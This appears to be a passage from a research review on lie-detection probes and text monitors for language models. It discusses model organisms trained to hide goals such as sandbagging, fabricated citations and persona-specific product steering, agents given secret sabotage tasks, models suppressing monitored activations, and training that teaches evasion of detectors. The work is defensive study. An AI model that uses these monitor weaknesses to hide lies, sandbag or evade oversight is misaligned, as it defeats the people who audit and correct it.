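Changing a probe's training data can greatly affect its performance, but it is hard to predict whether the change will help or hurt. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the design of the system prompts, more than to the layer or the rule for combining tokens. Pairs of instructions written for particular kinds of deception raised AUROC by an average of 0.108 across ten datasets, from a baseline not far above guessing. But different kinds of deception needed different probes, and an operator rarely knows which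 kind to expect. When Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on this more varied data, its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B.

A probe can do worse than chance on data unlike its training data. The research group EleutherAI tested five linear probes, and each one tended to score honest statements above lies on at least one such dataset. Adjusting the threshold can't correct these inverted scores.

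### Lies that come from training

A model that lies because of a hidden goal acquired during training has no instruction to lie in its prompt, so its activations may differ from those of a model told to lie. To test this, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, with seven kinds of secret among them. One invents citations when it answers questions about AI safety, another deliberately does badly at mathematics in English, and two silently assume that the user is a woman or a man. Each organism discusses its secret in its written reasoning but denies it in its answer.

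The researchers also checked whether the secrets affected behaviour in situations outside the training data. They asked one of the gender organisms to translate into French a sentence whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. It used the feminine forms but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Across a range of such situations, the gender organisms acted on their assumption about the user's gender 60% of the time with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. This is better evidence of a real belief than earlier open-weight organisms offer, though it is still incomplete.

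Detection fell sharply. The table lists medians for the organisms and, for comparison, for the same base models when prompted to lie.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

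For the Apollo probe, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means that it caught about 5% of the lies, if its false positive rate was 1%. Its AUROC of 0.75 means that it still scored a lie above an honest answer three times in four. Much of the fall therefore comes from the threshold, because the researchers had set it on ordinary chat and most of these lies scored below it. A lower threshold would catch more lies, but at this AUROC it would also cause many false alarms.

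The two probes failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in the system prompt of an ordinary Qwen model, without any extra training. The Apollo probe still performed at chance, so it does not generalise to this style of lie, whether the lie comes from a prompt or from training. The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that the training caused its lower accuracy on the trained model. This is worrying for anyone who wants to use such a probe to look for goals that a model picked up in training, because here the training changed something the probe relied on even though nobody was trying to defeat it.

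The judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had filtered the test in a way that helped it. To be sure that the organisms were lying, they discarded every transcript whose written reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief. The judge reads that same reasoning, so the filter removed the lies that would have been hardest for it to detect. Suppose an organism's reasoning reveals the hidden belief in 60 of 100 lies, and the judge catches 57 of those. Its recall is 95% on the filtered test, but 57% on all the lies if it misses the other 40.

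Problems with labels affect older results as well. Llama 3.3 70B, on which many earlier organisms are based, is poor at describing itself. When asked about four hidden behaviours it did not have, the model without any special training confessed to them in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for the two Qwen models. Cooney and colleagues also checked a popular dataset in which models supposedly hide what they know about hazardous science. Their checking model disagreed with 34% of the labels on the supposed lies. A detector that "misses" a mislabelled case may have been right, so both good and poor results on such data are hard to interpret.

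### More data and larger probes

In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results with the FIBS ("falsehoods in broad settings") dataset. Its 163,016 transcripts come from 28 sources. About three quarters are existing texts to which the researchers added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

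The amount of training data mattered more than its variety. AUROC on one of the agent benchmarks was still rising at the full training set of about 153,000 transcripts. At a fixed size of 15,000 or 39,000 transcripts, drawing on more of the 28 sources changed the average AUROC by at most 0.015. The size of the monitored model mattered too. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 14% of the deceptive steps taken by a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters and 75% of those taken by a Qwen model with 27 billion.

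The agent benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, give a model an ordinary job that uses software tools. In some runs, the system prompt also gives it a secret job, such as sending money to an attacker's account or opening a firewall. After each step, the researchers apply the probe to a follow-up question. Every step from the start of the secret job onward counts as deceptive. Earlier steps count as honest, even though the secret instruction is already in the prompt, so a probe that only detected the instruction would raise false alarms on them.

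The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena. The strongest text monitors, which saw the model's actions but not its reasoning, reached 97.7% and 97.6%.

The 1% false positive rate applies to each step, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the run. The largest Qwen model's BashArena runs averaged 66 steps. If errors were independent, an honest run of that length would have about a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. Errors tend to cluster, so the true figure is probably lower, but an operator who stops an agent at the first alarm could still interrupt a large share of honest work. The 1% rate is also optimistic because the researchers set each threshold using honest steps from the same benchmark, whereas an operator has to set it before seeing the unfamiliar tasks it will be used on. Long runs do, however, give the monitor more chances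 to catch a model that spends dozens of steps on a secret task.

BashArena shows how hard it can be to tell honest work from sabotage. In 610 of its 628 tasks, the agent can't reach a database server until it adds the server to the firewall's list of permitted addresses. Some honest agents switched off the whole firewall while troubleshooting and restored it later. A monitor that flags such a step is wrong about the agent's intentions, though an operator might still want to know about the step.

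FIBS also has little in common with ordinary use. Most of its transcripts are fairly simple tests, only 5.5% of them contain written reasoning, and other models wrote nearly all of the text that the probes learn from. In November 2026, FAR.AI, where Hollinsworth and colleagues work, followed it with a second dataset, *SynthDeception* (2026), which consists entirely of synthetic but realistic scenarios in which agents work in several fields. FAR.AI uses it to train new probes and to test how well the FIBS probes work on these scenarios as models get larger. Synthetic scenarios can widen the range of situations, but the lies in them still result from the researchers' design.

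### Lies that the transcript does not reveal

In the agent tests, a careful reader could in principle spot the deception from the transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested introspective falsehoods, which can't be spotted that way. One test used questions on which Chinese models often repeat their government's position. Every probe separated deceptive from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 98%, except on the smallest model. However, the researchers kept only the clearest cases, discarding between 81% and 92% of each model's answers because the judge's rating fell in the middle. A monitor may be less accurate on those answers.

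In the experiment with hints on multiple-choice questions, the researchers set the threshold in advance, using honest examples from FIBS. On every model with at least 9 billion parameters except Nemotron-3 Nano, the axial probe caught between 53% and 97% of lies, with false positive rates of up to 7%. Nemotron-3 Nano has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. On that model and the smallest Qwen, the axial and covariance probes wrongly flagged at least 20% of honest answers and sometimes nearly all of them.

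The most informative test used hidden goals, because seven of its eight organisms came from Cooney and colleagues. Each organism denied both goals it had and goals it lacked, and the probe had to distinguish the false denials from the true ones. With the written reasoning removed, the axial probe's AUROC was between 90% and 99.7% on five organisms, 81% and 83% on the two gender organisms, and 63% on the one that does badly at mathematics.

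These results look far better than a balanced accuracy of 0.52 or 0.65 partly because they use a different measure. Hollinsworth and colleagues mostly report AUROC, while Cooney and colleagues' main figures are balanced accuracies at a threshold set on unrelated chat. At a threshold that allows at most 2% false positives on each organism's own honest answers, the axial probe's median recall was only 40%. That gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.69, not far above the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65, even though the threshold was better suited to each organism.

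The AUROCs still show a real improvement. Hollinsworth and colleagues report a median of 0.94 for their axial probe and 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe on the seven shared organisms. They also tried simple linear probes on single layers, using their own training data and test questions. The medians for the deeper layers ranged from 0.74 to 0.86. At the best layer, the axial probe's larger design therefore accounts for 0.09 of the 0.19 gap. The remaining 0.11 or so comes from other differences that the researchers did not separate, including the training data and the choice of honest answers for comparison.

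Access to the written reasoning also helped. In the comparison that gave 0.94, the input included the reasoning in which the organism admits its secret. In the main hidden-goal test, the researchers removed that reasoning and added a follow-up question, and the median for the same seven organisms was 0.90. The average for the two gender organisms fell from 0.95 to 0.82, about what the Did-You-Lie probe had achieved. The axial probe kept its full advantage on the four organisms with other social or professional biases, such as the one that invents citations.

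A much simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and to denying a lie. A model that would still answer "Yes" may give "No" a higher probability after a lie than after an honest answer, and that difference is enough to rank the cases. The median AUROC was 0.91, the same as the axial probe's on all eight organisms, and median recall at the 2% threshold was 39%. The method clearly beat the probe on the gender organisms. The hidden-goal results are therefore better evidence of how much these organisms reveal under questioning than of the value of reading activations. The agent tests are stronger evidence for probes, since the best probe there caught more deceptive steps than the model's own probabilities did.

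The mathematics organism may have been a poor test case. Detection AUROC on it rose from 63% to 93% when the conversation first showed it doing badly on a mathematics question. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without this reminder, the organism may not believe that it has the goal it denies. But the reminder also makes the lie less hidden, because the denial then contradicts a deliberately wrong answer in the conversation. An auditor who doesn't know the secret also can't choose the right reminder.

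### Probes compared with text monitors

Many operators already have a text monitor and need to know whether a probe would add anything to it. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as mixed. Probes had matched or beaten text monitors on several tasks, but access to white-box tools (those that use a model's internals) had not helped an automated auditor find hidden behaviours. A 2025 benchmark by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim addressed the question by measuring how much a monitor improves when it receives probe scores as well as text.

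The SHADE-Arena results show how much a detector's reliability depends on the tolerated false positive rate. Each cell gives recall at false positive rates of at most 1% and at most 5%. Each row shows the probe with the highest recall at the 1% limit.

| Monitored model | Best probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.0% / 93.6% | 0% / 72.6% | 0% / 77.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% / 78.9% | 0% / 88.9% | 0% / 84.8% |
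| Kimi K3 | 64.5% / 89.2% | 0% / 85.0% | 65.1% / 92.0% |

The text monitors scored zero where too many honest steps received the maximum suspicion score, so no threshold could hold false positives to 1%. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused to assess some steps, and its provider's safety filter blocked others. The researchers counted all of these as maximum suspicion, including 1.7% to 2.6% of honest steps. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to too many honest steps on two of the models. At a 5% false positive rate, both text monitors beat the probe on Nemotron-3 Ultra, and GPT-6.1 Sol also beat it on Kimi K3.

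Refusals are a drawback for an operator who has to use such a service, but they are little evidence of whether text or activations carry more information. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that refused none of the steps it scored on SHADE-Arena, is a fairer comparison. As a text monitor of the largest Qwen model, it had a detection rate 25 to 28 percentage points lower than the best probe's across the two benchmarks, at a 1% false positive rate. That is good evidence for probes in this setting, especially since the Qwen model often mentioned its secret job in text that the monitor could see.

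No probe design was best on every model. The covariance probe, which uses how activations vary together across a response, was best on Qwen and Kimi K3. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, it caught 29.1% of deceptive steps at the 1% threshold, while the average of simple linear probes caught 45.6%. On Kimi K3, the linear average caught only 16.4%. An operator would need labeled examples from the monitored model to choose well.

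Text monitors also have strengths that a probe can't easily match. EleutherAI found that a trusted judge can use its own knowledge as a proxy for the other model's knowledge, and can consider the context of a whole run. The judge can also explain its verdict to a human reviewer. Probes need less compute because they reuse activations that the monitored model has already computed, or need only a short follow-up. But if an operator uses a probe to select which steps a text monitor checks, any lie the probe misses never reaches the text monitor.

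Both studies suggest that a judge is hard to outperform when it can read reasoning the model has written out honestly, but that a probe with plenty of training data can be the better monitor when the reasoning is missing or the operator can't see it.

### A goal that belongs to one persona

The most serious failure in the FIBS study occurred without an adversary. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth organism, bird-labs, to behave differently depending on whether the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise or free-tier customer. The model steers enterprise customers who ask about graphics processors toward Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and did so on 158 of 159 test questions. With free-tier customers it behaves like the original model, and it recommended Bird Labs on none of the 159. To keep the two behaviors separate, the researchers used a KL penalty, a training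 term that grows as the free-tier responses move away from those of the original model.

When asked, the organism denies having the goal under both prompts, which differ in a single line. With the enterprise prompt, the axial probe caught 94% of these denials at a 2% false positive rate, with an AUROC of 99.7%. With the free-tier prompt, it caught only 2%, about the rate at which it flags honest answers, so an operator would learn almost nothing from an alarm there. AUROC was still 75% on the free tier, which suggests that some trace of the goal remained but was too weak to push the scores over the threshold.

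Whether the probe made a mistake depends on what counts as the model's belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free-tier users "believes" it has no hidden goal. Its denial would then be sincere, and a lie detector would be right not to flag it. That doesn't help an auditor, who wants to know whether the *model* has a hidden goal, regardless of which persona holds it.

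The same problem could affect any audit that questions a model before release. Suppose a harmful goal is active in one context out of 1,000. An auditor who questions the model in 100 contexts chosen at random has less than a 10% chance of including one where the goal is active. A perfect lie detector would not improve those odds, because the model may not be lying in the other contexts. Cooney and colleagues' organisms hold their goals in every context, so tests on them can't reveal this weakness.

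Continuous monitoring is more likely than a one-off audit to catch the persona with the harmful goal. If that persona appears in deployment and lies, the monitor may detect the lie. The operator still has to run the monitor wherever the model can do damage, and may have very little time to act on the alarm.

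## Can a model hide its internal states just because it knows it is watched?

A model can know about a monitor and still be unable to act on that knowledge. At Levels 1 and 2, it knows something about the monitoring but receives no scores, and nobody retrains it. It can still choose a different wording, which may score lower, but some lies leave little choice of words. If an agent copied a file and a user asks whether it did, the obvious lie is "No." To hide that lie from an activation monitor, the agent would have to write the same word with different activations.

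Researchers call this ability activation control. Every model controls its activations in a trivial sense, because they follow from its weights and input. The important question for monitoring is whether an instruction or incentive can change how strongly a model represents something while its text stays the same.

### Copying one thing while thinking of another

The usual experiment comes from Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey told Claude models to copy out a sentence while either thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not thinking about it. To find a direction that represents aquariums, Lindsey recorded the model's activations on a prompt about aquariums and subtracted the average for other words. He then measured how closely the activations on the copied sentence aligned with that direction.

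Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. On Claude Opus 4.1, a promised reward worked about as well as a direct instruction. The difference was much smaller or absent when the prompt only mentioned the word in a positive or negative remark, so the effect depends on more than the word's presence in the prompt.

The models' control over their internal states was far from complete. After "don't think about", most models still represented the word somewhat more strongly than unrelated words. The difference in representation between the two instructions was typically larger in the older and less capable models.

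A replication on LessWrong, *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* (2026), found the effect in 14 open-weight models with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. Because even the smallest models show it, the researchers suspect a simple mechanism in which the instruction marks some content as worth attending to. If so, activation control would be a by-product of following instructions, and a model could do it without observing its own states.

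Self-observation could still help a model hide its internal states. Without the monitor's scores, the model can't check externally whether it has lowered a signal, so it would have to detect the signal in its own activations. Lindsey tested a related ability by adding concept vectors to models' activations and asking the models whether they noticed anything. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that Lindsey's conclusion about detecting such interventions is too strong. Even if the 20% figure is taken at face value, detection that unreliable would be a poor way to keep a signal below a threshold the model can't observe.

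### The Activation Controllability Benchmark

In August 2026, Kowalski and colleagues turned the copying task into a benchmark. Each of 25 open-weight models copies 50 neutral sentences, with an instruction about what to do with one of ten everyday concepts, such as bread or volcanoes. A trial doesn't count if the copy departs too far from the original.

Five of the six measures use the sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which expresses a change in units of ordinary variation. Suppose that without any instruction, a model's activations reach an average of 10 along the bread direction, with a standard deviation of 2 between sentences. If "think about bread" raises the average to 16, then

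d′ = (16 − 10) / 2 = 3

If the values follow a bell curve with the same spread in both conditions, a threshold that 1% of ordinary sentences exceed would catch 75% of the "bread" sentences. At a d′ of 0.5, the same threshold would catch about 3%.

| Measure | What it tests | Range across the 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | Does the concept rise when the instruction is to think about it? | 0.74 to 16.06 |
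| Suppress | Does "do not think about" push it below its level without any instruction? | −0.35 to 1.45 |
| Dial Rank | Do instructed intensities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 come out in the right order? (a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect) | 0.35 to 1.00 |
| Temporal Control | Does the concept appear in the requested part of the sentence? | −0.22 to 6.77 |
| Coverage | How much does it rise on the type of word where it is weakest? | −0.54 to 4.03 |
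| Layer Targeting | Does it concentrate at the requested layer? | −0.035 to 0.054 |

Most models could raise a concept and set its strength roughly as instructed. The high Engage values are probably due partly to the neutral sentences, which differ so little in how much they relate to bread that even a modest rise amounts to many standard deviations. The effect was strongest on punctuation and on words such as "the". Kowalski and colleagues suggest that copying these tokens uses less of the activations' capacity, leaving more of it free.

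No model could aim the concept at a chosen layer. Control appeared mainly in the deeper half of the network, and a layer can't write to the layers before it, so targeting a layer may be difficult for any transformer. A monitor designer might be able to exploit that limit.

To combine the measures, the benchmark converts each result to a value on which 0.5 means no control and 1 means full control. It then takes the geometric mean G, which a single weak ability pulls down sharply, and rescales it:

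S = 2G − 1

S ranged from 0.059 for GPT-OSS 120B to 0.538 for Llama 3.1 8B. These scores can rank models, but they are not percentages of full control and can't be converted into a monitor's recall. A model with no ability on Suppress and Layer Targeting would score only 0.59 even with perfect results on the other four measures, and Llama 3.1 8B's score is close to that limit. For Engage, Temporal Control and Coverage, a "perfect" result is one 2% better than that of the best model in the study.

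### Size, age and training

Llama 3.1 8B is one of the smallest and oldest models on the list. The largest, GLM 5.2, has 744 billion parameters and scored 0.271. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, a post asking for feedback on the benchmark, reports that the newest model scored lowest in five of the seven families, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They doubt that newer models have lost control of their activations, and think these models more likely do their "thinking" in some form that the benchmark doesn't measure. That is speculation, but it means a low score on a new model is weak reassurance.

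Control grows during a single model's training. Kowalski and colleagues measured it in published intermediate versions of two Olmo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. S was between 0.09 and 0.23 early in pretraining and about 0.38 in the finished base models. After the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, it was 0.42 for the smaller model and 0.40 for the larger one. Nobody had trained these models to control their activations. Part of the rise is presumably better instruction-following, since a model that ignores the instruction shows no control. The figures are single estimates without error ranges, so the small gain after pretraining may not be real.

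An operator can't count on a difficult task to prevent this kind of control, at least in Gemma 3 27B. Kowalski and colleagues gave the model 800 polynomial-factoring problems to solve while keeping a concept in mind. Its accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest problems to 11% on the hardest. The concept remained elevated in its activations, though perhaps less so on harder problems, and on the hardest ones the effect was no longer clearly different from zero. Thinking about a concept did not make the model's answers worse.

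A model told to suppress a concept can sometimes keep standard activation monitors from detecting it, even without being trained to do so.

### How much of the activation space can a model reach?

An instruction can't easily refer to a direction chosen at random, because such a direction has no obvious meaning, unlike "bread", a word the model has met countless times. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) specified such directions with a method borrowed from neurofeedback, in which people watch a live reading of their own brain activity and learn to change it.

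The researchers showed Llama and Qwen models a series of sentences, each with a label of 0 or 1 computed from the model's activations along one direction, and asked the model to imitate one of the labels. In one version the model wrote a new sentence. In the other the researchers supplied the sentence, so that only the activations behind it could change. The model had more help than an adversary at Level 1 or 2 would have, because the labels reveal how the reading responds to particular sentences.

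Control was strongest along a direction trained to separate moral from immoral behaviour. Among directions without a clear meaning, models had more control over those along which activations normally vary a lot. Ji-An and colleagues infer from this that the controllable directions form a space with far fewer dimensions than the full activation space. They sampled only some directions, so they have not measured the size of that space, but the pattern is plausible.

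Ji-An and colleagues trained their moral direction on labeled examples of a meaningful distinction, and deception probes are trained the same way. If models most easily control meaningful directions, a standard probe may read exactly the part of the activation space that a model can control. Ji-An and colleagues therefore recommend that monitors concentrate on less controllable directions.

In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) questioned how much control the earlier experiments had shown, because a model can match the labels by continuing a visible pattern. If the sentences labeled 1 are about helping people, another sentence about helping people will probably get the same label. Using a preset final sentence doesn't fully remove the problem, because the model may still have been preparing to write a different one.

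Aoki and colleagues therefore dropped the examples and had four models repeat one sentence for 50 turns, giving them a score after each turn without explaining how it was produced. Of 120 comparisons, 45 showed a statistically significant effect in the right direction, but every effect was smaller than half a standard deviation. Half of the comparisons concerned the model's own description of the sentence rather than its activations. More than half of the significant results came from a single dataset of film-review sentences. At the middle layer on that dataset, the probe's output also rose over the session when the scores were random, so a rise alone is not evidence of control.

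The later experiments by Baldelli and colleagues, described above, show that Aoki and colleagues were right that pattern-matching can explain at least part of the large effects. But three of ten models kept a little control even when the sentence was fixed.

### What do facts about the monitor add?

The models so far have had little information about the monitor reading their activations. A Level 2 adversary has more, and we might reasonably expect this to help it hide its internal states.

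Baldelli and colleagues compared sessions with and without an explanation of the monitor. The explanation covered the concept being measured and the meaning of a high score, and the models also saw their scores. This information did not help the models lower their scores. In three models, the instruction to lower the score tended to raise it by up to one point out of 100, mostly when the models knew which concept the monitor measured. One possible reason is that naming a concept makes a model represent it.

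*Out of Context Obfuscation*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, provides the most direct evidence at Level 2. It found that facts about a monitor lowered a lie-detection probe's recall only when they included a concrete strategy and the model had a strong incentive to use it. Level 2 therefore covers very different cases. A model that knows how a particular probe fails is in a much stronger position than one that has read a description of linear probes, and an operator gives away more by publishing a guide to a monitor's failures than by publishing its design. The paper raises the concern that a model with an existing tendency to scheme could already have the incentive and pick up the facts and strategy from its pretraining data.

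### From bread to lies

None of this shows that a model can hide a lie, because the benchmark's concepts are harmless and the copying task doesn't need them. A model can remove the concept of bread from its activations and still copy a sentence about a crowded bus, so a monitor that then detects no bread may be correct. A lying model has to keep the computation that produces the lie while reducing the signal that the monitor reads. It can't do this if the signal is that computation, but it may be able to if the probe has learned only something that usually accompanies lying.

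The results on Suppress don't resolve this question. They are close to zero for nearly every model, but a neutral sentence produces hardly any bread signal to remove. A model that can't lower a weak signal might still be able to reduce a strong one. Hiding a lie would require a model to lower a signal that its own behaviour has raised, and the benchmark doesn't test that.

Gemma 4 31B has by far the highest Suppress result, at 1.45. The next highest is 0.56, and the median is 0.21. But its overall score of 0.249 ranks 21st of the 25 models, so an operator who looked only at that score would class it as one of the safer models.

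A rough calculation shows why the difference could matter. If lies score three standard deviations above honest answers on a probe, the probe catches 75% of them at a 1% false positive rate. Recall would fall only to 68% if a model could lower those scores by the median Suppress result, but to 22% if it could lower them by as much as Gemma 4 31B lowered its concept scores. This assumes that control over a concept such as bread carries over to lying, and the benchmark gives little reason to believe it does. Deception may involve many parts of the activations at once, which Kowalski and colleagues suggest would make it harder to control.

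A commenter on the researchers' post raised a different objection. To obey "don't think about bread", a model plausibly has to represent something like "avoid bread", which may have a different direction from ordinary thoughts of bread. The benchmark would then show that different instructions produce different representations, and "control" would be too strong a word for that. The researchers replied that this is within the spirit of what they wanted to measure. The objection is mildly encouraging for people who run monitors, because an intention to hide something could leave its own trace, which a probe for bread would miss but another monitor might detect.

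The benchmark also made the task easier by telling the models what to do in the prompt, where anyone reading the transcript would see the instruction. The experiments therefore measure what models can do on request, and they provide no evidence that a model would begin to hide its states on its own after learning about a monitor. However, Kowalski and colleagues did not search for the most effective prompts, so their scores may understate what the models can do.

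The study used standard monitors that had not been trained against evasion, and monitors with that training might have done better. But companies tolerate far fewer false alarms than the study's 1%, which makes evasion easier. Kowalski and colleagues leave open which of these differences matters more.

The LessWrong replication used a test from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which a model deliberately answers questions about hazardous knowledge incorrectly. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B several instructions that might lower a deception probe's score, including one that only informed the model about the probe. No instruction lowered the score at any layer by more than measurement noise. Both models had shown clear control over their internal representations of harmless concepts, but that ability did not carry over to this test.

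Telling the models about the probe did not make them behave better either. Qwen3-32B gave deliberately wrong answers in 94% of cases without the notice and 92% with it, and Qwen3-14B did so in 92% without it and 95% with it. But the models were instructed to answer wrongly, so these results are weak evidence about whether a notice would deter a model with a choice.

In the other experiment, Baldelli and colleagues found that no model, on average, lowered its monitor scores as instructed, even with feedback that a Level 1 or 2 adversary would lack. The monitors already flagged the sentences that the models had to repeat, so there was a signal to lower. The deception monitor was the weakest of the six, with an AUROC of 0.71, so its result is less informative. The scores also drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. This drift was many times larger than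 the largest lasting effect of any model's control. An operator who keeps one threshold for a long conversation may lose more recall to this drift than to a model trying to hide.

For open models with up to 32 billion parameters, there is not yet a reason to expect that knowing about the monitor alone makes recall much lower than at Level 0. The evidence is thinner for the most capable models, because the two direct tests used no larger models and Lindsey's experiments on Claude used words like "aquariums" rather than lies.

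## What happens when the detector's verdicts reach training?

Training on a detector's verdicts can teach a model which lies the detector misses, whereas merely knowing about the detector does not. A training run may use tens of thousands of verdicts, and it updates the model's weights throughout. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) examines when this makes undetected lies more common and when it produces honesty instead.

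### A lie detector that helps with labelling

Developers train assistants partly on comparisons, in which labellers see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely. A labeller who can't spot a lie may well prefer it to an unwelcome truth. Checking every answer carefully would solve the problem, but it costs too much.

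Cundy and Gleave study a cheaper arrangement. The developer pays for careful checks on a small sample, trains a lie detector on the results, and then carefully checks only the answers the detector flags. This can save a lot when lies are rare. Suppose that 1% of answers are lies and that training the detector requires 100 known lies, which take about 10,000 random checks to find. If the detector then has 80% recall at a 1% false positive rate, it flags 1,790 of the next 100,000 answers. The developer has paid for 11,790 checks in total and caught 80% of the lies in that batch, whereas the same number of random checks would have caught 12%.

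To test the arrangement, the researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each has a system prompt with several facts, a question about them, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an entertainment app's log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is no. Every lie directly contradicts the prompt, so few examples are likely to be mislabelled.

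The detector is a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 5% of the examples. For the remaining examples, Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers with fixed rewards:

- lie that the detector misses: 2
- truthful answer: 1
- lie that the detector flags: −1

If one answer's reward exceeds another's by d, a simulated labeller prefers it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). An undetected lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie beats it 12% of the time. (The paper prints 5% for the second figure, which would need a gap of three points instead of two.)

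### When does lying pay?

At recall p, the average lie earns

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

A truthful response gets a reward of 1, and the average lie should get less than that once recall exceeds one third. At 70% recall, the average lie gets −0.1. From this calculation alone, a developer might conclude that a mediocre detector is good enough.

In the experiments, however, models trained with reinforcement learning became mostly deceptive when the detector's recall was below about 70 to 75%, though an appendix puts the threshold nearer 60%. One model trained with a detector at 57% recall lied in 93% of its test answers.

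The calculation fails because the model's lies don't have to match the mix in the dataset. Suppose that three quarters of the lies in the dataset are blunt denials, which the detector flags 90% of the time, and the rest are of another kind, which it flags 10% of the time. Overall recall is 70%. A blunt denial earns −0.7 on average, but a lie of the other kind earns 1.7, well above the reward for telling the truth. If training can reinforce the two kinds separately, it will favour the second, as in the earlier example of programming reports.

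The one-third rule therefore applies to each kind of lie separately. Training favors lying if it can find any kind of lie that the detector flags less than a third of the time. Most detectors probably have such gaps, so the risk that training teaches the model to lie depends heavily on how hard the gaps are to find.

In this study, the model in training never received the detector's verdicts directly. A separate reward model learned from the labelled pairs to predict which answers the labellers would prefer, and its predictions guided the training. To reward undetected lies more than detected ones, the reward model had to distinguish the two using only the text. This gets harder as recall rises, because the reward model has fewer undetected lies to learn from. At 95% recall, only one lie in 20 goes undetected.

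Cundy and Gleave measured this with a stronger reward model, trained on the numerical rewards instead of the labellers' choices. It could nearly always distinguish lies from the truth, but it correctly classified undetected lies as undetected only about 70% of the time when the detector's recall was 60%, 35% of the time at 88% recall, and almost never near 100%. Policies trained with this reward model also stayed deceptive up to a higher detector recall than those trained with the ordinary one. Both results fit the idea that the main difficulty is finding lies that the detector misses.

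The researchers doubt that this explains the whole pattern. As recall falls from 88% to 70%, the reward model's success at recognising undetected lies rises only from about 35% to 55%, while the policy's lie rate jumps from roughly 25% to 90%. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning concentrates on whatever scores highest. If the predicted reward for the best available lie rises slightly, it can exceed the predicted reward for the truth, and training then pushes the policy towards lying on every prompt.

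### Exploration and the KL penalty

The results above come from GRPO, an on-policy method, so the model learns from answers it writes during training. It writes eight answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If one of the eight is a lie that scores well, the model produces more lies like it in the next round, including variants that were never in the dataset.

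The researchers compared GRPO with DPO, an off-policy method that learns only from fixed pairs of answers, so the model gets no feedback on new wordings of its own. When the detector's recall fell below about 0.75, GRPO models lied in over 85% of their answers, while DPO models stayed under 25% at realistic levels of recall.

A DPO model can still learn how often the labellers preferred lies overall. At 80% recall this share is 0.2 × 73% + 0.8 × 12%, or about 24%, and it grows steadily as recall falls. The DPO models' lie rate also rose gradually, without the sudden jump seen under GRPO. A model trained at 82% recall lied in 15% of its answers.

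Staying under 25% is not clearly an improvement, since the original Llama model already lied on 22% of these prompts. Many of those lies came from prompts that state that outside actors have compromised the assistant and are forcing it to lie. The best GRPO result was 8%, with a detector at 95% recall. All of these rates come from a language model judge that agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so differences of a few points mean little.

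The KL penalty, weighted by β, also made a large difference under GRPO. It held the model close to a reference model that lied fairly rarely. At a recall of about 70%, the lie rate fell towards zero as β rose. With β below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and at the lowest values of β the answers became so formulaic that a reader would notice. At about 91% recall, β mattered much less, and under DPO it made no clear difference.

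The penalty lowers the model's reward for answers that the reference model would rarely give. In theory, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of telling a lie by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the extra reward for that lie over the truth. Suppose the reference model tells a certain undetected lie once in 1,000 answers, and the lie earns one extra point. With β = 1, the trained model would tell it in 0.27% of answers. With β = 0.1, it would tell it in 96%. GRPO rescales rewards, so the values of β used in training can't be put directly into this formula, but the exponential helps explain why a modest change in β can turn an honest model into a deceptive one. The penalty protects honesty only if the reference model is honest, and it also holds back useful learning. Cundy and Gleave question whether developers of the most capable models could accept a penalty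 strong enough to keep them honest.

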